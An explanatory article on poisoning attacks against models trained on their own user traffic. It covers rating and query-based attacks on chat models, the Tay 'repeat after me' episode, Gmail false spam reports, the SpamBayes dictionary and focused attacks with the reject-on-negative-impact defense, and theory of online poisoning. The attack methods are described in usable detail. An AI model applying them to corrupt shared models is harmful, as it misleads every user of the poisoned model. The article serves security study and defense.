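# Poisoning attacks on models that train on their own deployment traffic

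## How a deployed model trains on its own traffic, and what an attacker controls

A poisoning attack is an attempt to change what a machine-learning model learns by supplying some of its training data. Some attacks target models that keep learning after release. Developers of these models record the queries people type, the ratings they give and what they do next with the answers. They use these records, called deployment traffic, to train the model further or to train its successor. Anyone who can open an account can therefore write a small part of the training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay made the problem widely known in 2016, and ten years later several of the largest consumer AI services train on their users' conversations in some form.

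Developers want data from real use because it is hard to simulate. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a coding model called Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that developers mostly train such models in simulated programming environments, and that a computer is much easier to simulate than its user. GitHub reported that programmers accepted more suggestions from its coding assistant, Copilot, in several languages after the company began training on the interactions of Microsoft employees.

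### The training loop

In its general form the loop has five steps.

1. Users send queries to the model through a chat window, an editor or an app.
2. The model answers. It usually draws each answer at random from many possible ones, likelier answers more often, so the same query can produce different text on different occasions.
3. The system derives a training signal from the exchange, which fixes the direction in which training will push the model.
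4. The training program changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behavior. Some services change only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the main model as it was.
5. The provider puts the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) into service, and the next queries go to it.

The last step can affect all users or only one. Most providers serve everyone the same checkpoint. The alternative is to confine the change to one conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu et al., 2026) examines an experimental chat service that does this. Each session starts with an empty adapter. After answering a query, the service updates the adapter on that query and uses the updated adapter to answer the next one. It discards the adapter when the session ends. In symbols, φₜ = U(φₜ₋₁, qₜ), where φₜ is the adapter after turn t, qₜ is the user's query at that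 turn and U is the update rule. Once the provider has fixed U, the user's queries and their order determine how the adapter's weights change.

### Four kinds of training signal

A language model predicts the next piece of text, so it can train on any text, including a user's query. After each answer, the service in Feng and colleagues' study adjusts the adapter to raise the probability the model assigns to the words of the query. The update does not use the model's own answers. If a nurse pastes in a page of ward notes, the update moves the adapter toward the vocabulary of ward notes, and the model answers the nurse's next question with the adjusted weights.

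Other systems have the model respond to the same prompt several times. They use the most common final answer as a pseudo-label, which they treat as correct during training. Each response is a rollout, and the reward for matching the pseudo-label is a majority-vote reward. If a user submits an arithmetic problem and five of eight rollouts end in 42, those five earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. Training then makes 42 more likely, whether or not it is right. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies rewards of this kind to unlabeled prompts as they come in.

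Providers commonly use people's explicit ratings for preference tuning, which makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an imaginary animal called a wag. A user prompts the model to repeat, at random, either a sentence saying that wags exist or a sentence denying it, and gives a thumbs up whenever the model says they exist. Training on those ratings pushes the model toward claiming that wags are real.

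A system can also infer approval from users' behavior instead of asking for ratings. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a code-completion plugin that reports a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer does something else or ten seconds pass. The training update uses this report directly as a reward. The rule wrongly records a rejection when a programmer has only stepped away, and an operator has to hope that such errors cancel out over many users. RLinf, which develops open-source training software, lacked enough real traffic to test the rule at scale and used a second language model to grade the completions. Cursor's signals cover a longer period. Jackson and colleagues report improvement on measures that include whether the model's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied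 follow-up.

### What an ordinary user can choose

Security researchers start from a threat model, which describes what the attacker can see and do. For training on user ratings, Hillel and colleagues write each training record as (x, y, f), where x is a prompt, y is the response and f is a rating of +1 or −1. The attacker chooses x and f but cannot edit y, which the model generates. An ordinary user also has no access to the training code or other users' records. Feng and colleagues assume much the same access for their attacker, who sends queries, reads the answers, and knows that the service learns during a session but not how.

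Earlier research often assumed that the attacker controlled more than a chat user does. Hillel and colleagues observe that in studies of poisoned preference data, the attacker typically wrote both the prompt and the response, which in practice would require access to the provider's data. Attacks through a fine-tuning service also assume more control, because the customer uploads complete training examples.

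How much an ordinary account is worth to an attacker depends on the signal.

| Signal | What the attacker chooses | What the model or the provider supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the query | Every word of the training text, and its order | The update rule and its settings |
| Majority vote | The prompts | The rollouts, the vote and therefore the reward |
| Ratings | The prompts and the rating of each response | The text of the response |
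| Behavior | The prompts, and whether to keep, change or delete the output | The output, and the rule that turns an action into a reward |

Training on query text gives the attacker the most direct control over wording, but the update can only make that text more likely. With ratings, an attacker can reward a false statement and also punish the true one. With majority voting, the attacker can choose only the problems, so the attack has to work through errors or bad habits that the model already has.

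According to Hillel and colleagues, many developers have regarded ratings as a low-risk source of data for three reasons. Many honest users should dilute the influence of a malicious one, preference tuning should change tone and style but not factual knowledge, and users should be unable to write a training example because they can rate only what the model has written. The wag prompt easily gets around this last restriction because the attacker writes both sentences and the model copies one of them, producing a genuine model response with a genuine thumbs up. An attacker can also reduce the dilution by running many accounts that look like different people, which security researchers call Sybil accounts.

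A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike poisoning, it doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model. The two can occur together, because a long manipulative conversation may weaken a model's refusals through its context while the same messages also alter the weights. Feng and colleagues separate the effects by running identical queries once with updates on and once with them off, and attributing only the difference to the updates.

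An attacker who poisons web data acts earlier, publishing pages and waiting for a developer's crawler to collect them to train a future model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists material that OpenAI's crawler gathered between about 2018 and December 2025 separately from data from users of its products. The web attacker writes the whole document but gets no response from the model that will be trained on it. In deployment traffic, the attacker writes only the prompt and the model writes the response, but the attacker sees each response immediately and can repeat the prompt until a suitable one appears, then rate only that one.

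### Four questions to ask of each attack

Experimenters usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants. An attack with an ASR of 80 percent could be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on what the attacker had to do to achieve it and whom it affects. Four questions help determine how serious an attack is.

An attacker may control only the prompts, or also the ratings or follow-up actions, and may use one account or many. An experiment that lets the attacker write the model's responses gives an upper limit on what an attack could do, but it does not show what a member of the public could do.

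The poisoning ratio is the attacker's share of the training examples in an update. In an update on 2,000 examples, a ratio of 1 percent means 20 examples, which one person could produce in an afternoon. RLinf puts the traffic of Cursor's code-completion model at more than 400 million requests a day, and 1 percent of that would be more than 4 million requests. However, the ratio counts only examples that reach training, so each example has more weight if the provider trains on a small selection of its traffic, such as the conversations that users rated. When a session has its own adapter, an attacker in that session supplies all of the training data. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the success of poisoning depends on the absolute number of malicious examples, not their proportion. If that also holds for training on traffic, a larger service gets little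 protection from its size.

The attack can affect other users only if they share the changed weights. If the adapter belongs to one session, the attacker alters only the model that answers them, which can still do harm if they want to extract dangerous instructions. With a shared checkpoint, the change must also carry over to the questions other people ask, because they will not type the attacker's odd prompts. For example, a model that affirms the wag only when asked to choose a sentence at random would not mislead a student who asks it about zoology.

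How long the effect lasts depends partly on stored data. Discarding a session's adapter removes whatever the attacker put into it. A shared checkpoint keeps the change until later training overwrites it or the provider restores an earlier version, but restoring the weights does not remove the poisoned records from the stored data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set a five-year retention period for conversations that users release for training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows up to three years for feedback that human reviewers have seen. Unless someone finds and deletes a poisoned record, it can go into another training run long after the provider has withdrawn the first damaged checkpoint.

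### Which services train on user data in 2026

OpenAI may train on what individuals write in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google uses conversations with Gemini to train its generative models while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Anthropic asks Claude users to choose whether to allow training on their data, a policy that its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* reaffirmed in July 2026. Meta's training data includes people's interactions with its AI features. xAI (2025) reserves the right to train on conversations with its chatbot Grok but lets users opt out.

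Coding tool companies have adopted similar policies. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub began on April 24 to train on individual Copilot customers' prompts, the suggestions they accept or modify, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* permits training on prompts, code and editor actions when a customer has turned off Privacy Mode.

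At several of these companies, a rating overrides the privacy setting. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a user who has opted out rates a response from Google's model, Google collects the feedback and up to 24 hours of the user's preceding chats. xAI may train on feedback from people who have opted out, and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists thumbs feedback as a separate ground for using a conversation. An attacker will leave every sharing option on. When cautious users turn these options off, they remove honest conversations from the training pool, which raises the attacker's share of it, other things equal.

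Privacy measures can also complicate the defense. Anthropic detaches conversations from the user's ID before it trains on them, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. A provider that identifies a malicious account a month later may therefore have trouble finding the records that came from it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and xAI exclude business customers' data from training, though OpenAI's business customers can opt in. This exclusion narrows who can contribute data but does not limit who receives the trained model. In 2025, for example, Anthropic told consumers that their data would lead to "better models for all users."

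Under most of this language, a company "may" train on a conversation. The European disclosures are firmer because they concern particular models. OpenAI disclosed that it did not train GPT-5.5 on interactions with that model, but did train it on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports training on both kinds of interaction, and adds that employees' use of internal versions may contribute data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists chats with Gemini Apps as a source. None of the three disclosures gives the number of conversations or their share of the training data, so an outsider cannot work out how many poisoned examples would make up 1 percent.

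All of this is compatible with periodic retraining, in which a provider gathers data for weeks or months, filters them, trains a new version and tests it before release. GPT-5.5's training data include some from as late as February 2026, and the model reached the European market on April 23. The interval between versions can be short. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) are dated February for Claude Opus 4.6, May 28 for Opus 4.8 and July 24 for Opus 5. Release dates are only a rough guide, since we can't tell from them which months' conversations went into each version. Meta adds new data on a "rolling, ongoing basis," but this describes how it collects data and doesn't establish how often the weights change.

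Continuous updating, or online learning, trains a model on data as they arrive. The session adapters in Feng and colleagues' study change after every query. Cursor comes close to this with a shared model, releasing a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, frequent updates help because training works best when the responses come from the same version of the model that is learning from them. Frequent updates also help an attacker, who can try a prompt in the morning, see what the new checkpoint does in the afternoon and adjust. Under periodic retraining, the attacker has to wait months for a result, and the responses they elicited may be used to train a model that would never have produced them. The provider also has months to inspect the data instead of hours.

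## Two attacks on live systems: Microsoft's Tay and Gmail's spam filter

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that anyone could talk to on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Tay imitated the speech of an American teenager, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. The company promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to each user.

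On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, reconstructed the day from public posts. At 11:00 a.m. users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, opened a thread about Tay and began baiting the bot, apparently without knowing how it worked. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me." Five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/. People then shared screenshots of the results, often leaving out the command that had produced them.

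Tay signed off just after midnight. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, including praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft spent the morning deleting the worst of them, and a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills." The bot later returned briefly. According to a Guardian report included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, it tweeted about smoking drugs before Microsoft took it down again.

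On March 25, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He attributed the episode to a coordinated attack by a subset of people. He wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but "had made a critical oversight for this specific attack." The BBC's *Tay* (2016) noted that Lee did not explain what the vulnerability was, and Microsoft has never published the mechanism.

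### Did Tay learn from its users?

The "repeat after me" tweets are not evidence that Tay learned, because a few lines of fixed code can echo a user's text without changing how the program behaves afterward. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were such copies. Nextgov's *Microsoft's Chatbot Became a Racist Jerk After Less Than a Day* (2016) also said it was unclear how much Tay had learned, since users had goaded or commanded the bot into many of its remarks.

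Thomas first wrote that Tay had stored users' phrases and was reusing them in other conversations. He withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. He came to think the command was a scripted rule that developers had left in by mistake. According to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, Thomas traced the rule to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that works from written scripts. On this account, Tay's failure was a software-testing error. But Thomas had no access to Tay's code and acknowledged that he might be wrong.

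Some of Tay's offensive tweets were not prompted by the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." The Verge took such replies as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. Thomas thought this one looked like the ordinary output of a program that recombines phrases from a large body of text. Microsoft had built Tay partly from public data, so the phrases could have been there before launch. Tay also contradicted itself within 15 hours, calling feminism a "cancer" and saying that it loved feminism. It may never have had a consistent position for users to corrupt, or it may have been learning from users who disagreed with one another.

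The best evidence that Tay was learning is a statement that Microsoft gave to Business Insider on March 24: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The statement leaves unclear which part of Tay was learning, and from whom. If the bot only tailored its speech to each user, as Microsoft had advertised, a troll could have changed only the replies that troll received. To show that users had poisoned a shared model, someone would have needed to ask Tay the same neutral questions before and after the abuse, from an account that took no part in it. Comparing Tay with a copy that had learning switched off would have been even better, but only Microsoft could have run that test. Feng and colleagues later used this kind of control in their study of chat sessions.

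Later reference works describe the mechanism with more confidence than this evidence allows. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, has an entry called "Tay Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalog of attacks on AI systems. MITRE states there that abusive tweets led Tay to generate similar content for other users. PromptRiskDB, which republishes MITRE's material, has a longer version that says the "repeat after me" command skewed Tay's dataset, the claim Thomas could not substantiate. MITRE cites Lee's statement, but Lee did not describe how the bot learned.

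Tay is therefore weaker evidence of poisoning than its fame suggests. Users certainly made Tay publish hate speech, but it is unknown whether they also changed a model. Microsoft could have prevented much of the hate speech with simpler measures than securing a training process. In Fortune (2016), for example, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested a list of blocked terms or human moderation for the first few days.

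A much smaller bot offers a clearer example of learning, though the only evidence is its developer's account. Thomas quotes a programmer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after launch. The programmer used the logs to trace the behavior to one hostile user. The bot kept running and improved as it learned from other people, but it still made occasional racist remarks months later.

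### Spammers against Gmail

The attacks on Gmail had a commercial motive. Google's Elie Bursztein describes them first-hand in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. Google recorded at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

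A "not spam" report labels a message as legitimate. If the filter trains on that label, it becomes more likely to accept similar messages, and enough false labels can move the boundary between what it accepts and what it blocks. Bursztein calls this model skewing. A spammer has more control than someone rating a chatbot, because the spammer writes the email and can then label it through any account that receives it.

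Bursztein does not give the number of reports or accounts in any of the four attempts, so the poisoning ratio is unknown. He also does not say whether any attempt let more spam through or how Google responded. The case shows that organized attackers have repeatedly tried to poison a major live system through its feedback button. They may have persisted because earlier attempts worked, or only because false reports take little effort.

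Even a successful attempt might have had a limited effect, because Gmail combines a system that tracks senders' reputations, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other techniques that Google keeps secret. A spammer who shifted one of the classifiers would still have had to get past the rest.

In place of a report on Google's own response, Bursztein recommends three measures to anyone who runs such a filter.

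- Make sure that a small group of users or internet addresses cannot supply a large share of the training data. The operator can cap the number of examples from each user, or give each further example from the same user less weight.
- Compare the newly trained classifier with the previous one before release, for instance by running both on the same traffic and looking at where they disagree.
- Keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify accurately before it launches.

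The first measure works only if accounts are hard to get. Bursztein notes in the same article that rate limits have encouraged a black market in accounts and internet addresses, so an attacker who reaches the limit can buy more of them.

People can also use reports to get a system to penalize someone else. In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein advises against linking feedback directly to a penalty, and expects people to abuse every feedback mechanism sooner or later.

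### How a dictionary disabled SpamBayes

Spam filters were among the first security products to use machine learning and, as the University of Idaho's *Lecture 11 AML in Spam Filtering, URL Detection, Cyber Physical Systems* (2023) notes, among the first that attackers targeted. Most early attackers disguised their spam rather than tampering with the filter. According to the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), Barreno and colleagues had described attacks on training as a separate category by 2006. Spam filters were highly vulnerable to these attacks because spam changes constantly, so a filter has to keep retraining on recent mail, and anyone who knows an email address can add to that mail for almost nothing.

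In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much damage poisoning could do to SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes that an organization retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its members receive. It also assumes that the attacker can write the body of an email but has little control over its header, and that the filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam. The attack works even though the attacker cannot get a false label into the training data.

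SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Let a be the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and b the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The raw score is

a / (a + b),

so a word that is equally common in both kinds of mail scores 0.5. The filter moves the scores of words it has rarely seen toward a preset value. To judge a new message, it takes up to 150 of the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them into a score for the whole message. By default it accepts a message that scores 0.15 or less, marks it as spam above 0.9, and labels anything in between "unsure."

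The attacker sends emails that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. SpamBayes learns these emails as spam, which raises its count of spam messages containing each of those words. Suppose an organization has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and a supplier's name appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. The name's raw spam score is 0.20. After 101 attack emails that include the name, the score is 0.84, and the name counts as evidence of spam. The score of a very common word rises much less. If "meeting" appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam, the same 101 emails raise its score only from 0.20 to 0.23.

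So few messages are enough because they make up a large majority of the messages that mention the supplier, even though they are only 1 percent of the inbox. Nelson and colleagues also point out that words do not affect one another's scores, and that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. The attacker therefore has no reason to leave any word out.

The tests used samples from a public collection of 92,189 emails, drawn largely from the archives of the energy company Enron. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails added to 10,000 messages, a poisoning ratio of 1 percent, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. Most people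 would switch the filter off at that point and then see all the spam.

A ratio of 1 percent understates the attacker's contribution because the attack emails were very long. Nelson and colleagues report that when attack emails made up 2 percent of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker had written roughly 86 percent of the text. A limit on message length would have made the attack harder, though an attacker could respond by choosing words more selectively.

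Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which blocks one particular message. In their example, a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid sends the customer spam containing the competitor's name, its products and other words likely to appear in the bid. They tested the attack on 20 target emails, with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of a target's words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the targets.

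The Berkeley attacker uses correctly labeled spam to make a filter reject good mail, whereas the Gmail spammers used false "not spam" labels to get their spam accepted. Nelson and colleagues did not test false labels but warned that such labels could allow more powerful attacks.

### Testing each message before training on it

The same study introduced a defense called reject on negative impact. To decide whether the spam filter should train on a new message, the operator trains one small filter on a sample of existing mail and a second on the same sample plus the new message, then tests both on a separate set of messages whose correct labels are known. If the second filter makes substantially more mistakes, the operator excludes the new message from training.

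In the first trial, Nelson and colleagues used five samples, each with 20 training messages and 50 test messages, and averaged the results. The test flagged every dictionary email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4.

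Members of the group later ran a larger trial with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, in which attack emails made up 1 percent of the training data. The table gives the share of legitimate mail that the filter correctly accepted. For the focused attack, it gives the share of target messages correctly accepted.

| Attack | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
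| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, 30% of the target's words guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

The test again removed every dictionary email, but it did little against the focused attack, because a message written to block one future bid hardly affects how the filter classifies the mail that the operator has on hand for testing. Even when the attacker guessed all of the target's words, the test removed only a quarter of the attack emails.

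The test also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It wrongly discarded about 3 percent of ordinary messages, and the share of legitimate mail that the filter accepted fell from 97 to 95 percent. But the share of spam it caught rose from 80 to 87 percent, perhaps because some honest examples reduce a filter's accuracy more than they improve it. Computing time is the larger drawback. Training took about a hundred times as long in the group's unoptimized version, because the operator has to retrain several filters for each new message. The test may also slow down legitimate learning, since a new kind of spam can look harmful because it is unlike the old kind.

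A member of the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adding the test to the filter. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that choosing training messages by hand was already something similar, done "just intuitively."

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defense that needs less computation. A dictionary attack raises the scores of all messages, so they let the filter reset its cutoffs to match the new scores. The filter then stopped marking legitimate mail as spam, but it labeled almost all spam "unsure," even at a poisoning ratio of 1 percent.

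Retraining a large language model once per conversation would take far too much computation. Bursztein's golden dataset applies the same idea to a whole update, so the operator runs one test per release instead of several training runs per example. A failed test shows that something in the update did damage, but not which examples were responsible. Focused attacks can still succeed, because neither method can detect damage to a subject that the test set does not cover.

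### The public record since Tay

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a confirmed attack in which someone poisoned a deployed language model through its own traffic. The best-known recent failure of training on user feedback, a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, involved no attacker.

MITRE records another incident in which outsiders supplied bad data through a public service. In a case dated 2020, the security company McAfee noticed a surge of samples from one ransomware family on VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. Someone had used a program to generate many mutated versions of a single file. Some of them would not run, yet they were still classified as ransomware. MITRE calls this poisoning but does not report that any particular detection model got worse. Trend Micro, another security company, contributed a case that it describes as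 based on a real data poisoning attack. That case concerned a model hosted in a cloud container, rather than poisoning through the queries and ratings of ordinary users.

Attackers still target language models. MITRE added at least 25 cases to its catalog between December 2025 and July 2026, and many of them involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. None of those 25 describes users changing a deployed language model's weights through its traffic. In one case, MITRE, citing Anthropic, reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. Someone who wanted to poison a model through its traffic could use the same kind of network.

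The lack of reports may mean that such attacks are rare, that providers stop them, or that nobody has noticed a successful one. Tay's users wanted an audience and published their results within minutes, but an attacker who wants a chatbot to recommend a certain product, or to repeat a false claim about a company, benefits from keeping the attack secret. The effect would probably appear months after the conversations that caused it. Because the model also makes many ordinary mistakes, a user who received the false claim would have no reason to suspect an attack.

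The provider is only slightly better placed to find out. The Gmail attempts were large enough to stand out in Google's data, but a campaign of a few hundred ratings on one narrow subject might not be. A provider that suspected an attack would have to find the responsible records, which it may already have separated from the accounts that produced them, and then train a comparison model without those records to confirm that they had caused the behavior. Outsiders cannot do this because they have neither the training data nor the earlier checkpoints. They depend on the provider to disclose an attack, as they did with Gmail. Bursztein's account of the Gmail attempts appeared several months after they began and did not give their results.

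## Classifiers updated one example at a time: what the theory proves

Some classifiers adjust after every example and then discard it, unlike a spam filter that an organization retrains periodically on stored mail. For the simplest of these, we can derive mathematically how far an attacker can move the model and how long that takes.

Consider a program that tracks the average size of the requests reaching a web server. It keeps an estimate w, and each time a new value x arrives it makes the update

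w ← w + η(x − w).

The learning rate η is a small number that sets how far each input moves the estimate. With η = 0.01, each input moves the estimate 1 percent of the way toward the input's value. Suppose honest inputs average μ and an attacker supplies a random share ε of the stream, always with the value a. The average input is then (1 − ε)μ + εa, and the estimate settles around that value, shifted from μ by ε(a − μ).

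An attacker who supplies 5 percent of the inputs, each 20 standard deviations above the honest average, eventually shifts the estimate by one standard deviation. The remaining distance shrinks by 1 percent at each step, so 90 percent of the shift happens within about 230 steps. The attacker supplies only about a dozen of the inputs in those steps. Once the attacker stops, honest inputs undo the shift at the same rate.

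The operator can limit the damage by clipping, which replaces any value more than 3 standard deviations from μ with the value at that limit. The largest possible shift is then 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 standard deviations. Clipping, medians and trimmed means all work without identifying the attacker.

This calculation assumes that the operator knows where honest inputs lie. Normal traffic changes, so many intrusion detectors instead measure each input's distance from the current average, and the limit moves with the average. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes a detector that rejects inputs beyond such a limit. An attacker who controls all the traffic can move the average any distance by placing each input exactly at the limit, and the number of inputs needed grows only in proportion to that distance.

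When the attacker controls only part of the traffic, honest inputs pull the average back, and Kloft and Laskov prove a strict upper limit on the shift. In the running-average example, a limit of r standard deviations gives a shift of εr/(1 − ε). For ε = 5 percent and r = 3, that is 0.16 standard deviations, barely more than with a fixed limit. The result holds only if the detector keeps accepting honest inputs. If the average moves so far that the detector starts rejecting them, they pull it back less, so the operator also needs to watch the false alarm rate.

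### When the order of the data matters

The timing of the attacker's inputs can matter as much as their number. Suppose the attacker sends twelve inputs, each clipped at 3 standard deviations, over 230 steps. If they are evenly spaced, the final estimate is about 0.14 standard deviations too high. If all twelve arrive at the end, the error is 0.34. If they all arrive at the start, later honest inputs remove most of the effect, and the error is 0.04.

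Whether the attacker should wait until the end depends on when people use the model. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two settings. In the semi-online setting, the operator uses only the final model, so the attacker tries to maximize f(w_T), where f measures the harm and w_T is the model after T examples. In the fully online setting, the model makes predictions while it learns, so the attacker tries to maximize the sum f(w₁) + … + f(w_T). A chatbot that a company trains on a stream of conversations and then releases once is closer to the semi-online setting, while Cursor's Composer, which is updated frequently, is closer to the fully online one.

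The learner is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses one of two labels based on the sign of the total. It trains by online gradient descent, taking a small step after each example in the direction that reduces its error on that example. The attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and can alter a fixed number of examples within set limits. Since changing one example affects every later version of the model, the attacker traces the effect through the later updates and adjusts the example to increase the harm.

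Trying every combination of positions would take far too long, so Wang and Chaudhuri tested three shortcuts. The Incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently offers the largest gain. The Interval attack searches for the best run of consecutive examples to alter. Teach-and-Reinforce alters a block of examples at the beginning and then more at regular intervals.

Wang and Chaudhuri compared these order-aware attacks with an older attack that ignores the order of the data and with simple label flipping, using streams of 400 examples from four datasets. The best order-aware attack did more damage than either alternative, although the order-aware attacks were not very effective on the simplest dataset, a synthetic one with two features. The paper shows the gain only as curves of test accuracy, without a summary number. The experiments support the claim that using the order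 helps an attacker, but they don't support a general estimate of how much it helps.

The most effective positions to attack depended on the learning rate. With a constant or slowly falling rate, semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream, as in the running-average example. With a rapidly falling rate, they concentrated on the beginning, because early examples move the model furthest and later ones move it too little to correct it. Models with rapidly falling rates were also the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of many recent versions of the classifier, so that no version depends heavily on a few examples, but they did not test this.

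### An attacker who plans ahead

No real attacker can read the whole stream in advance. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) considers an attacker who sees only the current model and the data so far. It treats the attacker as a controller that repeatedly alters incoming examples to steer the model toward a target. Each step adds a penalty for the model's distance from the target and another for altering the incoming example. The attacker tries to minimize the total penalty over time, with later penalties counting slightly less.

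The attacker repeats three operations.

1. Use the examples seen so far to estimate what future data will look like.
2. Simulate a stretch of future data and calculate the cheapest series of alterations.
3. Make only the first alteration, observe the next example and plan again.

In one experiment, the attacked program sorted numbers into two clusters and kept an estimate of each cluster's center. The true centers were −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted to move the estimates to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, an attacker who did nothing had a total loss of 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimized only the immediate loss, did little better at 3,372. The planning attacker's loss was 1,265, almost the same as the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew all the data in advance. The planner made large alterations early to move the centers quickly, and then needed only small ones to hold them in place.

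On ten tasks with real data, planning matched the clairvoyant result in all seven cases where the attacker could look 80 steps ahead. In the other three, computing time limited the attacker to looking 20 steps ahead, and the attack did worse than the clairvoyant one.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on what the attacker loses by having to estimate the distribution of the data. Let d be the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, C the largest possible cost of one step, and γ the discount factor, which sets how much each later step counts. The attacker's total cost exceeds the best achievable by at most

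γCd / (1 − γ)².

When the number of possible examples is finite, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations the attacker has seen. But it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the bound is 9,900 × C × d, while the total cost can never exceed 100 × C, so the bound is uninformative unless d is below about 0.01. Even with only 100 possible examples, the paper's formula requires more than a million observations to guarantee a d that small with 95 percent confidence. In the tests on real data, attackers did well after seeing 1,000. The bound also compares the attacker with someone who knows the distribution, not someone who knows which examples will come next. The evidence that knowing the upcoming examples adds little comes from the experiments.

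A greedy attacker can do much better if it gives enough weight to the model's next state. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (*Attacks on Online Learners*, 2023) set this weight by simulating the attack on past data. Their greedy attacker, which altered labels rather than inputs, performed almost as well as the clairvoyant one and used a small fraction of the computation that reinforcement learning required.

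They also found that accuracy can collapse suddenly. In their simplest model, the attacker wants the classifier to give the opposite of every correct answer, and c is the price of altering labels. With large batches of data, the classifier's weights settle at the correct weights multiplied by

1 − 2/(c + 1).

At c = 1.5 the multiplier is 0.2. The weights have shrunk by 80 percent, but their direction is unchanged and the classifier still gets every answer right. At c = 0.8 the multiplier is about −0.11, and every answer is wrong. An operator who monitors only accuracy would see no problem until the multiplier crossed zero.

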